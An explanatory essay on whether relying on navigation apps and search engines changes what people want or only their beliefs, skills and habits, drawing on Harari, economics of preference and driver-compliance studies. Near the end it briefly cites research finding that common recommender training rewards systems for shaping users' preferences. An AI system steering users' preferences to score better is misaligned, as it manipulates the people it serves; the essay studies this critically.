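# Does reliance on search engines and GPS show that technology reshapes human preferences?

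## The claim, and what it would mean for a preference to change

People use navigation apps and search engines for small everyday decisions. A navigation app such as Google Maps proposes a route to a destination, and a search engine such as Google returns an ordered list of web pages, now often below a machine-written answer. Users commonly drive the proposed route and open one of the first few results. When they do so without working out the answer for themselves, they defer to the machine. Hardly anyone disputes that this happens, but people disagree about whether it shows that technology has changed what its users want, or only what they believe, what they do by routine and what they can manage alone.

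### Harari's argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made one of the best-known versions of the claim in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an essay for *The Atlantic*. He predicted that people would willingly give up authority over their lives as experience taught them to trust algorithms more than their own feelings, and that they would eventually lose the ability to make many decisions themselves. As evidence, he wrote that within two decades billions of people had come to rely on Google to find trustworthy information, that their ability to find it independently was shrinking, and that the top results already defined "truth". He thought the same process had affected people's ability to find their way around.

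Harari explained the driving example in a Nautilus interview, *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*. After a couple of years of following Google Maps, he said, "you no longer have a gut instinct of where to go." The authority to choose passes in practice to the algorithm, though the driver keeps it in theory. Harari also said that people go along with this because the recommendations need not be perfect, only better on average than their own choices.

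In *A Future Without Free Will*, excerpted from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, Harari gives a further reason for handing over control. If firms and governments learn to manipulate emotions precisely enough, people will have to discount their own feelings, much as a pilot with vertigo must ignore his senses and trust the instruments.

The strongest version of the argument is roughly as follows. A tool gives better answers than its user would, so she learns to rely on it. She stops practising the skill, and it decays. Without it, she cannot tell when a recommendation is bad for her, so her right to overrule the tool no longer protects her. Her wants then form around whatever the tool offers, and whoever controls the tool influences what she wants.

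That chain contains three claims, about trust, ability and authority. Growing trust is a change of belief, because the user now thinks the tool is more reliable than she once did. Shrinking ability is a change of skill, which studies of spatial memory can test directly. Neither implies a change in what she wants. Only the claim about authority could concern preferences, and only on one reading of "authority".

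In a conversation in the Talks at Google series, Harari explained what he means by "authority". Liberal economics treats customers' desires as the highest authority, and liberal politics does the same with voters' choices. Authority in this sense could move to a machine if people keep their desires but let the machine choose the means, or if the machine starts to form their desires. Someone who lets an accountant fill in her tax return gives up much of her control over the form, but how much tax she wants to pay hasn't changed. The Google Maps example, as Harari tells it, also involves handing over only the means. In the *Atlantic* essay, he does write of technology "subverting human desires", but he qualifies the phrase with "possibly" and is writing about information technology and biotechnology combined.

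Harari denies that people's desires were ever their own, because nature and culture have always shaped them in ways that individuals neither control nor understand. It would therefore be unfair to answer him by simply saying that people's desires are their own. The new development, he thinks, is that a company or a government might soon know a person's inner life better than she does, and could use that knowledge to steer her. This may well be a serious worry, but a commuter following GPS directions is weak evidence for it. Other writers, including Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger, have argued that everyday tools shape tastes and values themselves.

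### Terms for what might change

In ordinary speech "preference" covers almost anything that shows up in a choice. The question needs finer terms.

| Term | Meaning | In driving | In searching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | Acting on a machine's recommendation without working out the answer oneself | Turning left at the app's prompt | Opening the top result without looking at the rest |
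| Belief | A view about the facts | "The app's route is quicker than mine at this hour" | "The top result is usually reliable" |
| Skill | An ability to do the task unaided | Crossing town from memory | Tracking down a good source through references or a library |
| Habit (routine) | A response set off by a familiar cue, without a fresh comparison of the options | Starting the app on getting into the car, even for the trip to work | Typing every question into the same search box |
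| Basic preference (taste) | A ranking of outcomes for their own sake, which stays the same when only beliefs about the facts change | Liking a road by the river more than a motorway | Enjoying a long essay more than a summary |
| Derived preference | A ranking of means, which follows from tastes together with beliefs about what each means will deliver | Preferring the app's route because it should be quicker | Preferring one search engine because it should find the page sooner |
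| Value | A standard that a person endorses on reflection for judging outcomes | Thinking that one ought to know one's own city | Thinking that one ought to check a claim before repeating it |

The distinction between basic and derived preferences matters most here. In *Preference Change*, a philosophical introduction to the subject, Strohmaier and Messerli call basic preferences "fundamental" and illustrate the distinction with two lottery tickets. You are indifferent between them until you learn that the left one has won, and then you prefer it. In a loose sense your preferences have changed, but you wanted a winning ticket all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates changes driven by belief from changes in a person's basic evaluations. Its example of the first is someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents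 cavities, and who may drop the preference if she stops believing it.

"I prefer the app's route" normally expresses a preference that depends on beliefs in this way. Decision theory makes this exact. In the version that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, a person ranks acts by their expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each way the world might be by the utility of what the act would then bring about, and adding up the results. The utilities represent what she cares about, and the probabilities represent what she believes.

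Suppose a driver cares only about time, and each minute on the road has a utility of −1. Her own route always takes 30 minutes. The app's route takes 20 minutes if the traffic data are right and 45 if they are wrong. As a new user, she gives the data a 50 per cent chance of being right, so the app's route has an expected utility of −(0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 45) = −32.5, against −30 for her own, and she takes her own. Some months later, experience has raised that probability to 90 per cent, above the 60 per cent at which the two routes are equally good. The app's route now has an expected utility of −(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 45) = −22.5, so she follows it. Her ranking of the two routes has reversed, although she values each minute the same as before.

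A change of taste could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a second driver trusts the app at 90 per cent from the start, but her own route runs along the river and she counts the view as worth ten minutes. Her route scores −20, which beats the app's −22.5. If the view later becomes worth only two minutes to her, her route drops to −28 and she starts following the app too. Her beliefs are the same as before but she values the view less, and somebody watching the two cars could not tell her change from the first driver's.

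One rough way to tell whether a preference is basic or derived is to keep asking for its justification. A driver might say that she prefers a route because it is quicker, and that she wants the quicker route because she wants to be home for supper. Strohmaier and Messerli observe that such questioning ends where people can say only that they like one thing more than another. In most cases people stop mentioning the route well before that point, which suggests that their preference for it is derived. Strohmaier and Messerli allow that a preference can be both basic and derived, as when a citizen prefers democracy for its own sake and also because she thinks it reduces corruption. A driver might likewise follow the app because it is quick and also because she enjoys not having to decide.

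New information usually changes only derived preferences, but Strohmaier and Messerli point out that it can also disturb basic ones, which makes Harari harder to dismiss. They describe a sociable person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses the wish for company. The letter changed her desires directly, rather than her beliefs about how good parties are. A navigation app could conceivably do something similar on a much smaller scale. A driver who sees her arrival time tick up and down on a screen might begin to mind two-minute delays that she never used to notice. So even if the app worked by informing her, one still has to ask whether the information altered what she cares about.

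Two views in economics would settle the question without evidence. On the first, behaviourism, a preference is just a pattern of choice, so any lasting change in what people choose is a change in preference. The claim that navigation apps change preferences is then true but trivial. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view and take preferences to be mental states that cause choices. Harari must assume the same for his warning to have any content.

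The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took the opposite extreme in 1977, proposing that basic tastes never change. On this view, people who gave up padded shoulders after the 1980s had wanted social distinction all along, and the jackets had stopped providing it. If that were always true, no app could change a basic taste. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that stable tastes can often be made to explain behaviour, but sometimes only with so many added assumptions that a change of taste is the simpler explanation. They also warn that it is too easy to invoke a change of taste whenever behaviour is puzzling. Route-following is not very puzzling, and stable tastes explain it without contrived assumptions, since drivers wanted to arrive sooner long before they had phones.

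Values differ from tastes in that a person can hold a value while acting against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preferences about preferences, such as those of a smoker who would prefer not to prefer smoking. Similarly, a driver may think she ought to know her own city and still start her navigation app every morning. Using the app does not show that her value has changed, which would require that she no longer endorse it on reflection.

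### What the two tools compute

A navigation app treats the road network as a graph, a set of junctions joined by stretches of road, and gives each stretch a weight. *Efficient Fastest-Path Computations in Road Maps* (2018) sets out the standard problem, which is to find the route whose stretches have the lowest total weight. If the weight is the length of the stretch divided by the highest possible speed on it, that route is the "fastest path". Real travel times depend on the hour, and *Time-dependent shortest paths in bounded treewidth graphs* (2017) notes that a modified form of Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic method for such problems, can allow for this. The algorithm works outward from the start, always extending from the junction it can reach soonest, and stores the arrival time at each junction so that it can look up the travel time on the next stretch at that moment.

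The criterion need not be time alone. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) presents a method that works backwards from recorded trips to the preferences that drivers seem to have had, and reports a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality at a global scale. Here the influence runs from people's preferences to the machine. (It could also go round in a circle, if the drivers on those trips were already following the app.)

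A search engine works from an index of pages collected in advance. It retrieves pages that match a query, scores each for estimated relevance and lists them from the highest score to the lowest. The score may draw on the words on the page, the links to it and the behaviour of earlier users. Relevance is an estimate of how well the page suits the query, not how likely it is to be correct, even if designers add signals that favour reliable sources. When people treat the top result as the truth, as Harari says they do, they infer this themselves from its place in the list.

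The user of either tool chooses the goal by typing in a destination or a question, and the software works out how to get there or where to look. The division is not perfectly clean, since search boxes suggest queries, map apps propose restaurants to people who have only decided to eat out, and few drivers ever pick the criterion by which the app compares routes. But it distinguishes these tools from systems that would choose the goals themselves. The magazine *The New Atlantis* has described one such system, a Google thought experiment called the Selfish Ledger. The program at first pursues a goal that the user has given it, but later suggestions might be made "not by the user but by the ledger itself". A Google spokesperson said that the idea was meant only to provoke discussion. *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari and Gardels's interview about Harari's later book *Nexus*,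 includes a similar idea, with Harari calling AI an alien agent and denying that it is a tool. That description, whatever its merits, fits a program that sets goals far better than one that finds the quickest way to an address the user typed in.

### The possible verdicts

Suppose a driver found her own way five years ago and now follows a navigation app on every trip. Perhaps the only thing that has changed about her is that she has learned the app is usually right. If it became unreliable, she would go back to her old routes within the week. In that case, her derived preference has changed only because her beliefs have.

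Or her routine may have changed, so that she starts the app without comparing, even on mornings when she knows the direct road is clear. She may instead have lost an ability, so that she can no longer find her way when she drives without the app. Her taste or values would have changed if she no longer cared about the river road, or no longer thought that she ought to know her city, while her beliefs about the app stayed the same.

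The same explanations could apply to someone who always clicks the first result. She may trust the ranking more than before, click without thinking, or have forgotten how to find a source any other way. If her tastes had changed, she might, for example, no longer like long essays. Search can also affect people's values in a way that route-finding mostly cannot, because people ask search engines what is right, healthy or worth doing, and the pages they read may change their standards.

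Several of these changes can happen together, and they will if Harari's account is right. People who trust a tool use it, the use becomes routine, and their own skill fades. Acting without the tool then takes more time and effort and carries a greater risk of error. Once the difference is large enough, following the app is the better choice even for a driver whose tastes have not changed, and she may still think she ought to know the way herself.

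## How to tell a changed preference from a changed belief, cost or habit

A driver could therefore come to depend on a navigation app without wanting anything different. Some economists think that nearly every lasting change in behaviour can be explained without a change in preferences, while others think that the institutions people live under change what they want.

### The case for stable tastes

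Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, wanted economists to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, never by changes in taste. They conceded that nobody could prove directly that tastes are stable over time and similar among people. But they argued that assuming this yields better explanations, because appealing to a change of taste is "a convenient crutch" that stops economists from looking for other causes.

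The proposal works only if "price" includes more than what shops charge. In their model, people want market goods only as inputs, which they combine with their own time and skill to produce the things they do want. Each of these things has a "shadow price", which is the full cost to that person of producing one more unit. A household maximises U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is one of these things and depends on the goods, time, skill and other inputs used to produce it. When someone becomes more skilled at producing one of them, its shadow price falls and she produces more of it, even though U stays the same for life.

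Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to be. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds skill in listening. A practised listener needs less time to get the same appreciation, so he consumes more of it even though his taste hasn't changed.

The same model applies to finding one's way, but in reverse for app users. If their ability shrinks as Harari describes, the shadow price of finding their own way rises and they do it less, while U stays the same. The model also predicts that a permanent change in the environment will alter young people's behavior more than old people's, because older people have already invested in knowledge suited to the old conditions and have fewer years left to benefit from learning anything new. A sixty-year-old cab driver who ignores the app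 and a grandson who has never driven without one could therefore have identical tastes.

Stigler and Becker treat habit as a way to save the time and effort of making decisions. Suppose a shopper searches for the best price p, at a cost C, and then returns to the same shop for r purchases before searching again. With each purchase, the price she pays gets worse by a proportion δ. Her combined cost of searching and overpaying is lowest when r is roughly √(2C/(δp)). The same formula works for a commuter if we measure in minutes instead of money. If her trip takes 30 minutes, comparing routes takes 1.5 minutes of attention, and her chosen route gets 0.1 per cent worse with each trip, she should compare routes once every ten trips. She follows a routine on the other nine because comparing takes time, not because her tastes have changed.

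Of Stigler and Becker's examples, advertising is the closest to search engines. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising exists to create desires. They answer that it changes what consumers believe they will get from a product, "correctly or incorrectly". On this account, a search engine that wrongly convinced its users that its top results were the best would have changed their beliefs but not their tastes. So the stable-tastes view isn't especially comforting, since people can still be misled.

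### The case for tastes that institutions form

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, disagreed. He argued that markets, firms and schools influence not only prices but also whom people meet, what tasks they perform and which behaviour is rewarded, and that people come to want different things as a result. He lists five ways this might happen: institutions may frame choices, affect people's sense of competence and self-determination, change which norms survive, set the tasks that people practise, and alter how people learn values from one another.

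The effect of tasks is the most relevant to navigation, since an app takes a task away. Bowles relies on the sociologist Melvin Kohn, whose group surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland. Men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in raising children and in their leisure. Independent men may seek out independent jobs, so Kohn's group also followed people over time and estimated the influence in each direction. They found that personality affected the job and that the job also affected personality. Robert Karasek studied Sweden between 1968 and 1974, when employers were experimenting with job design, and found that workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

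Something similar might happen to drivers who only obey prompts, although a working week under a foreman is much more exposure than twenty minutes of turn-by-turn directions. Bowles wrote that few of the five effects had evidence that would convince "a confirmed skeptic", and that nobody knew how long the acquired traits last once the environment that produced them is gone.

Part of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. Bowles defines a preference as any lasting attribute of a person, other than her beliefs and capacities, that accounts for what she does, including habits and addictions. By that definition, a driver who has only formed a new habit has a new preference, even if she would rank the outcomes as she did before.

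But he also offers a substantive criterion. A changed preference, unlike a response to local incentives, must help explain what the person does outside the setting that produced it. If a driver follows the app only in a city centre where the road closures change daily, we can explain her behaviour by the conditions there. If she also stops wandering around foreign towns on holiday and gives up walking with a map, then something about her has changed.

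Bowles's criterion can rule out an explanation that depends on the setting, but it can't separate a changed taste from a changed belief or skill, because people carry those from one setting to another too. Kohn's own explanation was that people learn lessons on the job and apply them to the rest of life, which Stigler and Becker could easily accept. A man who has found that initiative pays, or who has become good at it, has reason to show initiative elsewhere and to teach it to his children. Similarly, a driver who had lost her sense of direction would leave the map at home, just as one whose tastes had changed would.

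### Why choice data cannot settle it

It is hard to tell whether a preference has changed, even with plenty of data on what people choose. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) explains why. People who have experienced something, such as a spell of employment, are more likely to experience it again. This may be what Heckman calls true state dependence, where the experience changed them, so that an otherwise identical person without it would now behave differently. Or people may differ in lasting ways that the data do not record, and past behaviour predicts later behaviour only because both reflect those differences. He calls this spurious state dependence.

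He illustrates the difference with urns. Everyone draws a ball in each period, and the event happens to those who draw red. In one version, people have urns with different mixtures of red and black balls and put each ball back after drawing it, so the urns don't change. In another, all the urns start the same, but anyone who draws red adds more red balls to her urn.

With the unchanging urns, half of all drivers might use an app on 90 per cent of their trips and the other half on 10 per cent. Of those who used it on their last trip, 82 per cent would use it on the next, compared with 18 per cent of those who did not. No driver has changed, although it looks as if using the app leads to more use. With the changing urns, every driver starts with one red ball and one black. Drawing red means using the app, and each time a driver draws red, she adds another red ball. Using the app on the first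 trip therefore raises her chance of using it on the second from one in two to two in three, while the chance for drivers who did not use it stays at one in two.

The remedy is to follow the same people for long enough to compare each person's earlier and later behavior. Heckman did this for married women's employment and found that past work raised the chance of present work among women past their childbearing years. He also found that methods that accounted poorly for differences between women greatly overstated this effect. Comparing people with their earlier selves can still mislead, because circumstances also change for reasons unrelated to past choices. A driver who moves to an unfamiliar city, for example, may start using a navigation app and keep using it because of the move.

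Econometricians have better methods now, but they still have trouble separating habit from lasting taste. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) examines 47,933 soft drink purchases by 8,100 households and finds strong persistence, which might reflect true state dependence (past choices affecting later ones), lasting differences in taste, or both. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) describes a statistical test that can reject the assumption of stable types. But a rejection doesn't show whether past choices affected later ones, the people themselves changed, or temporary moods and circumstances carried over from one period to the next. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) warns that models which leave out state dependence tend to make habit look like indifference to price. Someone studying drivers could similarly conclude that they don't care about travel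 time when they have only stopped checking it.

Even a perfect solution to Heckman's problem would not show whether tastes had changed, because his definition of true state dependence covers any change in "preferences, prices, or constraints" that results from the experience. A researcher could prove that using an app causes people to use it more and still not know whether those people had lost a skill, learned to trust the app or stopped enjoying the alternative. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) similarly notes that shoppers' persistence in buying a brand does not explain why they are loyal to it.

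### Four reasons to follow the app

To find out whether a preference, belief, cost or habit has changed, someone has to change one thing at a time and see whether the choice reverses. Suppose a driver values each minute saved at 1 unit. She gets 2 units of pleasure from finding her own way, but the effort takes away 1, so navigating without an app is worth 2 − 1 = 1. Using the app is worth 1 unit for each minute she believes it will save. At first she believes it will save none, so she navigates without it, since 1 is more than 0.

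Any of four changes would lead her to follow the app. She may come to believe that it saves 4 minutes, which makes it worth 4 to her, more than the 1 she gets from going alone. Her skill may fade until the effort of going alone rises to 4, which makes going alone worth 2 − 4 = −2, less than the app's 0. Her pleasure in finding the way may fall to 0, which makes going alone worth 0 − 1 = −1, also less than the app's 0. Or she may start the app every morning out of habit, without comparing the two options, even though none of these numbers has changed.

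Three interventions separate a changed preference from a changed belief, effort or habit. The first tests for belief by telling her, convincingly, that the app will save nothing on this trip. The second tests for effort by watching her on a route she knows so well that the effort is 1 again, whatever has happened to her skill elsewhere. The third tests for habit by making her choose afresh, for instance with a screen that stays up until she picks either the app or her own route.

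| What has changed | Alone / app | Told that the app saves nothing | On a well-known route | Made to choose afresh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief (saving now 4) | 1 / 4 | Goes alone (1 / 0) | Follows app (1 / 4) | Follows app (1 / 4) |
| Skill (effort now 4) | −2 / 0 | Follows app (−2 / 0) | Goes alone (1 / 0) | Follows app (−2 / 0) |
| Taste (pleasure now 0) | −1 / 0 | Follows app (−1 / 0) | Follows app (−1 / 0) | Follows app (−1 / 0) |
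| Habit (no comparison) | 1 / 0 | Follows app without comparing | Follows app without comparing | Goes alone (1 / 0) |

If she goes back to her own route after getting the information, her belief had changed. If she does so on the familiar route, she had lost skill, and if she does so when forced to choose, she was acting from habit. If her taste has changed, she follows the app in all three cases.

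A real driver may change in several ways at once. Suppose she believes that the app saves 4 minutes and has also lost her navigation skill. Telling her that it saves nothing lowers the app's value to 0, but going alone is worth −2, so she keeps following the app and her belief seems not to have mattered. Applying all three interventions together is safer. The app is then worth 0 and going alone is worth her pleasure minus 1, so if she still follows the app, her pleasure must be below 1.

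Even this would miss a smaller drop in her taste for going without the app. If her pleasure has fallen from 2 to 1.5, going without it is still worth 0.5, so she still does it. To detect the change, a researcher would have to vary the promised time saving and record the point at which she switches to the app, which has fallen from one minute to half a minute.

### How the tests can go wrong

The information test works only if the driver believes what she is told. If she has watched the app beat her own guesses for years, she may discount a stranger's claim that it is useless today, and her trust in the app would then look like a lost skill or a taste for using it. The message may also interrupt her habit by making her stop and think, as well as correcting her belief. A comparison group that is interrupted in the same way but told nothing about the app would show how much of the effect comes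 from the interruption.

The test can make a subtler mistake when she starts to value her time more. Suppose she has always believed that the app saves half a minute, which is worth 0.5 to her and not enough for her to use it. Then she grows impatient, and each minute matters four times as much to her. The app is now worth 2, so she follows it. If she hears that it saves nothing today, she goes back to her own route, and the test counts this as a changed belief, although only her taste has changed. Asking her how much time she expects the app to save, both before and after she starts using it, would reveal the mistake.

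On a well-known route, familiarity may reduce the pleasure of navigating along with the effort. Someone who enjoys working out a route has little to work out on the way to her own office. She might follow the app there and appear to have lost her taste for navigating, even though only her skill has faded. Drivers who have never used an app could serve as a check. If they also see no point in navigating unaided on that road, it is unsuitable for the test.

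Forcing people to choose interrupts their routine but doesn't familiarize them with the alternatives. Someone who has to pick a search engine from a list may pick the one she knows because she doesn't know what the others are like. In one field experiment, researchers addressed this by paying Google users to use Bing for a while. A strike that closed parts of the London Underground gave commuters a similar chance to try other routes.

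Inexperience creates a more basic problem for judging tastes, because people may not know their own. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it*, model a consumer whose tastes are fixed but unknown to her. She estimates how much she likes each thing from her past experiences, much as a statistician would fit a regression. If two things always come together, she can't tell which she enjoyed, and a firm that controls the combinations can slow or even stop her learning.

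Something similar could happen to a driver who finds her own way only when her phone has died and she is already late. She blames the stress on navigating and rates its pleasure at 0, when on a calm day it would be 2. She would follow the app under all three interventions and appear to have lost her taste for navigating, when she has only formed a false belief about how much she enjoys it. A few unhurried weeks without the app would give her better evidence of that. But they would also rebuild her skill and might give her a taste she never had.

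The table identifies a change of taste only by ruling out the other explanations it lists, so any explanation missing from the list would be mistaken for a change of taste. Applying Bowles's criterion to activities where skill doesn't matter helps avoid this mistake. A driver who no longer enjoys finding her way should also have lost interest in exploring on foot in places where she can't get lost. If she still loves exploring that way, something other than her taste probably explains why she follows the app.

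### Which preferences should count

The diagnosis also affects how we judge whether the driver is better off. Economists commonly infer what people prefer from what they choose, a method called revealed preference, and treat a free choice as a sign that the chooser gains by it. If the driver's tastes are stable, we can judge her situation by the same preferences throughout and check whether she does gain.

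If she follows the app because she believes it saves 4 minutes, she gains 3 on every trip if she is right and loses 1 if it saves nothing. A driver acting from habit gets 0 when she could have had 1, minus the effort of stopping to compare. A driver who has lost her skill is right to follow the app, given the skill she has left, because 0 is better than −2. But she used to get 1 from the same trip. If using the app wore away her skill, it has left her worse off by her own unchanged standard, though we couldn't tell this from her present choices.

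If her taste has changed, there is no single scale for measuring whether the app makes her better off. Going alone would be worth 1 per trip by her old taste and −1 by her new one, so following the app leaves her worse off by 1 on the old scale and better off by 1 on the new. Both calculations are correct, and we can't settle which to use by looking at her past or present choices. A regulator who corrects a false belief or interrupts a bad habit helps her get what she already wants, but one who tried to restore her pleasure in finding her own way would first have to decide that her old taste was better.

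Economists have traditionally avoided such questions. Milton Friedman called this a division of labour and wrote that "the economist has little to say about the formation of wants", which he left to psychologists. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, reply that comparing how well different economic systems serve people depends largely on a theory of how preferences form. Bowles adds that one person's preferences affect others in ways that no contract covers, as a taste for smoking does, so the public has an interest in how people acquire them. Bowles's argument has little force for a driver's enjoyment of back roads but more for search, because the answers people are willing to accept affect what they tell others.

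Conversational software has made the problem more pressing. The Australian Treasury lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026) contrasts a shopper who reads reviews to choose a brand of sneakers with one who asks a chatbot whether to buy sneakers at all or spend the money on a night out with friends. When the software helps form the wish, the lecture raises the question: "whose preferences are we observing?" It concludes that revealed preference holds under narrower conditions than before. It cites a survey in which 74 per cent of customers in the Asia-Pacific region reported using AI tools to discover, track or learn about products. That shows how widely people use the tools, but they may be using them only to learn facts, which would change their purchases without changing their tastes.

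Someone choosing a standard could use the driver's old tastes, her present ones, or those she would endorse on reflection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers eight intuitive answers to the corresponding question of which preferences an AI system should try to satisfy when its user's preferences change over time and the system can influence them. It also finds that common ways of training recommender systems come closest to standards that reward the system for influencing its users' preferences. The danger is that if an app earned credit for satisfying whatever tastes its users ended up with, a driver who had stopped enjoying her own route would count as a success.

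## Following a route because it is expected to be better

People may follow a navigation app because they believe its route is better. This explanation is the easiest to check against everyday driving because it predicts when people will follow the app, as well as how often. They should follow it on unfamiliar trips or when they could save a lot of time, and ignore it where they think they know better. A driver who had simply come to like being guided would have less reason to care how much time the app saves or how often it is wrong.

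### How many drivers use sat-nav, and how many ignore it

In 2026 the RAC, a British motoring organisation, surveyed 1,601 UK drivers about sat-nav, which covers phone apps as well as devices built into the car. TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS* reports that 91 per cent use it: 8 per cent on every journey, 30 per cent on most trips and 53 per cent occasionally. Among users, 89 per cent said that they sometimes ignore the directions, and 12 per cent that they follow them without question. (The two figures add up to 101, presumably through rounding.)

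A survey for the car finance firm Carmoola, published in April 2026, seems to contradict this. Visavadia (2026), in *Drivers ditch road signs for sat navs*, wrote that 90 per cent of motorists use sat-nav "for most trips, including short routes", whereas the comparable RAC figure is 38 per cent. Most likely, Carmoola's 90 per cent is the share of drivers who use sat-nav at all. That would match the RAC's 91 per cent. It would also match a 2022 survey of 1,000 people for Zuto, another car finance firm, in which 92 per cent used sat-nav on some occasion, according to Moran (2022) in *Drivers rely on sat navs when driving somewhere new*. Carmoola's other results support this explanation. Among drivers aged 25 to 34, whom Visavadia presents as especially dependent, 28 per cent said they use sat-nav on every journey and a further 20 per cent said they rely on it even for quick errands or trips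 they know well, which together is under half. But neither news report gives the wording of the questions, so this is a guess.

It also leaves part of the gap unexplained. In Carmoola's survey, 23 per cent of over-45s said they used sat-nav on every journey, almost three times the RAC's figure for drivers of all ages. The two firms may have asked different kinds of people. Visavadia describes Carmoola's 2,000 respondents as adults, while The Natural Navigator's *Gen Z Can’t Navigate Without Apps, Study Finds* (2026) calls them drivers and says the survey was mainly about car maintenance. Zuto's results were closer to the RAC's. According to CiTTi Magazine's *New survey highlights dependency on sat navs*, 13 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women used sat-nav every time they drove, as did 22 per cent of all drivers aged 25 to 34. A reasonable estimate is that about one in ten British drivers,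 and a larger share of young ones, use sat-nav on every trip.

In an earlier survey of 3,000 drivers by the insurer Swinton, reported by LA Car, 79 per cent had also defied their sat-nav because they thought it was wrong or knew a better way. Sowetan's *Men don't even listen to their sat nav* (2011) gives the figure for men as 83 per cent. Swinton and the RAC probably asked different questions, so 79 and 89 per cent don't make a trend, but they give no sign that drivers became more likely to follow their sat-navs over fifteen years. Most British drivers evidently still have the gut instinct that Harari thinks app users lose, and they act on it. It is harder to tell whether that instinct is any good, because drivers can't take both routes at once to compare them, though the RAC reports that going against the sat-nav worked out for 84 per cent of those who did.

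### Comparing the proposed route with the one driven

Drivers' accounts of their own trips may be wrong, and a few research teams have tried to compare them with recorded trips. For *The Impact of Smartphone Applications on Trip Routing* (2021), Guin, Hadi and colleagues studied drivers in Atlanta, who had to find other routes after a section of bridge on the I-85 motorway failed in March 2017. In 2018 the team interviewed 237 drivers at street events, an arts festival and a football tailgate. They also asked Android users for their phones' location histories from March and April of both 2017 and 2018.

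A quarter of the interviewees said they follow the suggested route on every trip, and another 46 per cent said they follow it on 80 to 99 per cent of trips. Seventy-eight per cent typically used an app for first-time trips and 74 per cent for infrequent trips, but only 46 per cent did so for their regular commute and 34 per cent for other regular trips.

The location histories added little. Only 27 people supplied usable ones, and only 10 of those histories covered enough days in Atlanta for the main analysis. The team did not use them to calculate how often drivers left the suggested route. The estimated share of trips on which people used an app stayed the same after the bridge closed. If people follow apps because they expect to gain, their use should have risen, since the closure made what drivers already knew about the roads less useful. But ten drivers are too few to rule out a moderate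 rise, and the team had to infer app use from how often and how accurately each phone logged its position.

A 2015 trial in Amsterdam produced far more data. Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial*, studied an app called Superroute, which almost 20,000 people used at least once. The app marked the main decision points on each route. The team counted a trip as fully compliant if the driver never left the route, substantially compliant if the driver left it but the app did not have to set new decision points, and noncompliant if the app did have to set new ones. Of the 15,577 trips they could classify, about a fifth were fully compliant and about half were noncompliant. The classified trips included only those on which the driver had switched on the navigation. On about 88 per cent of all trips, participants used the app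 only to look up routes or departure times before leaving.

*The Analysis of Drivers’ Compliance Rate in Car Navigation Systems* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2010) used logs from a commercial navigation service in Seoul, covering about 26,000 route requests over two days in December 2009. Drivers’ compliance ranged from 65 to 79 per cent, depending on the distance and time of travel.

For *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, Samson and Sumi (2019) recruited 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, who already used navigation apps or in-car systems. They mounted cameras in the cars, had the drivers record their phone screens, and interviewed them afterwards. On 53 of 65 trips, the driver left the first recommended route at least once.

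| Study | Evidence | How often drivers followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guin and colleagues | Interviews with 237 drivers in Atlanta | 71% said they follow on at least 80% of trips |
| Wilmink and colleagues | Logs of 15,577 trips around Amsterdam | Fully or substantially on about half of trips, fully on about a fifth |
| Lee and colleagues | Logs of about 26,000 route requests in Seoul | 65–79%, by distance and time of travel |
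| Samson and Sumi | Video, GPS and screen recordings of 65 trips by 17 drivers | Without any deviation on 12 trips (18%) |

Averaging these rates would be a mistake, because a single wrong turn counts as a deviation in only some of them. Drivers appear more compliant when the definition of following a route allows small deviations. Samson and Sumi's 18 per cent is close to the Amsterdam figure of one fifth, and both refer to trips with no deviation at all.

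Wilmink and colleagues also could not see what drivers intended, and some will have left the route for reasons other than overruling the app, such as picking up a friend. Samson and Sumi describe a similar difficulty with a study by Fujino and colleagues, who analysed four years of GPS tracks from a small part of Kyoto. Drivers there left the recommended routes mainly near tourist areas and at junctions with poor signs, but Fujino's team didn't know whether the drivers had been following the guidance in the first place.

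Even so, people probably overstate how often they follow an app's advice. Only 13 per cent of users of Superroute's sister app for concerts and other events said in questionnaires that they had not complied with its advice, but 53 per cent of event trips were classified as noncompliant in the logs. Part of the difference may arise because the questionnaires did not separate advice on routes from advice on when to leave.

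### Why drivers follow in some places and not in others

A simple model shows how local knowledge affects the choice. Suppose a driver cares only about arriving sooner. Before looking at the app, she expects its route to save her m minutes compared with her own. The variance of that guess is v, which is small where she knows the roads and large where she doesn't. The app then displays a saving of s minutes, and she knows from experience that such figures have an error variance of e. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, her best estimate of the true saving is an average of the two figures, weighted by their precision:

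(e × m + v × s) / (v + e)

She should take the app's route if this is above zero.

Suppose she thinks her own way is a minute quicker, so m = −1, and the displayed savings are typically off by two minutes, so e = 4. Near home, her own guesses are typically off by one minute, so v = 1 and her estimate is (−4 + s)/5. She follows the app only if it displays a saving of more than four minutes. In a strange town, her guesses are typically off by six minutes, so v = 36 and her estimate is (−4 + 36s)/40. A displayed saving of seven seconds is then enough for her to follow the app, even though she wants the same thing in both places.

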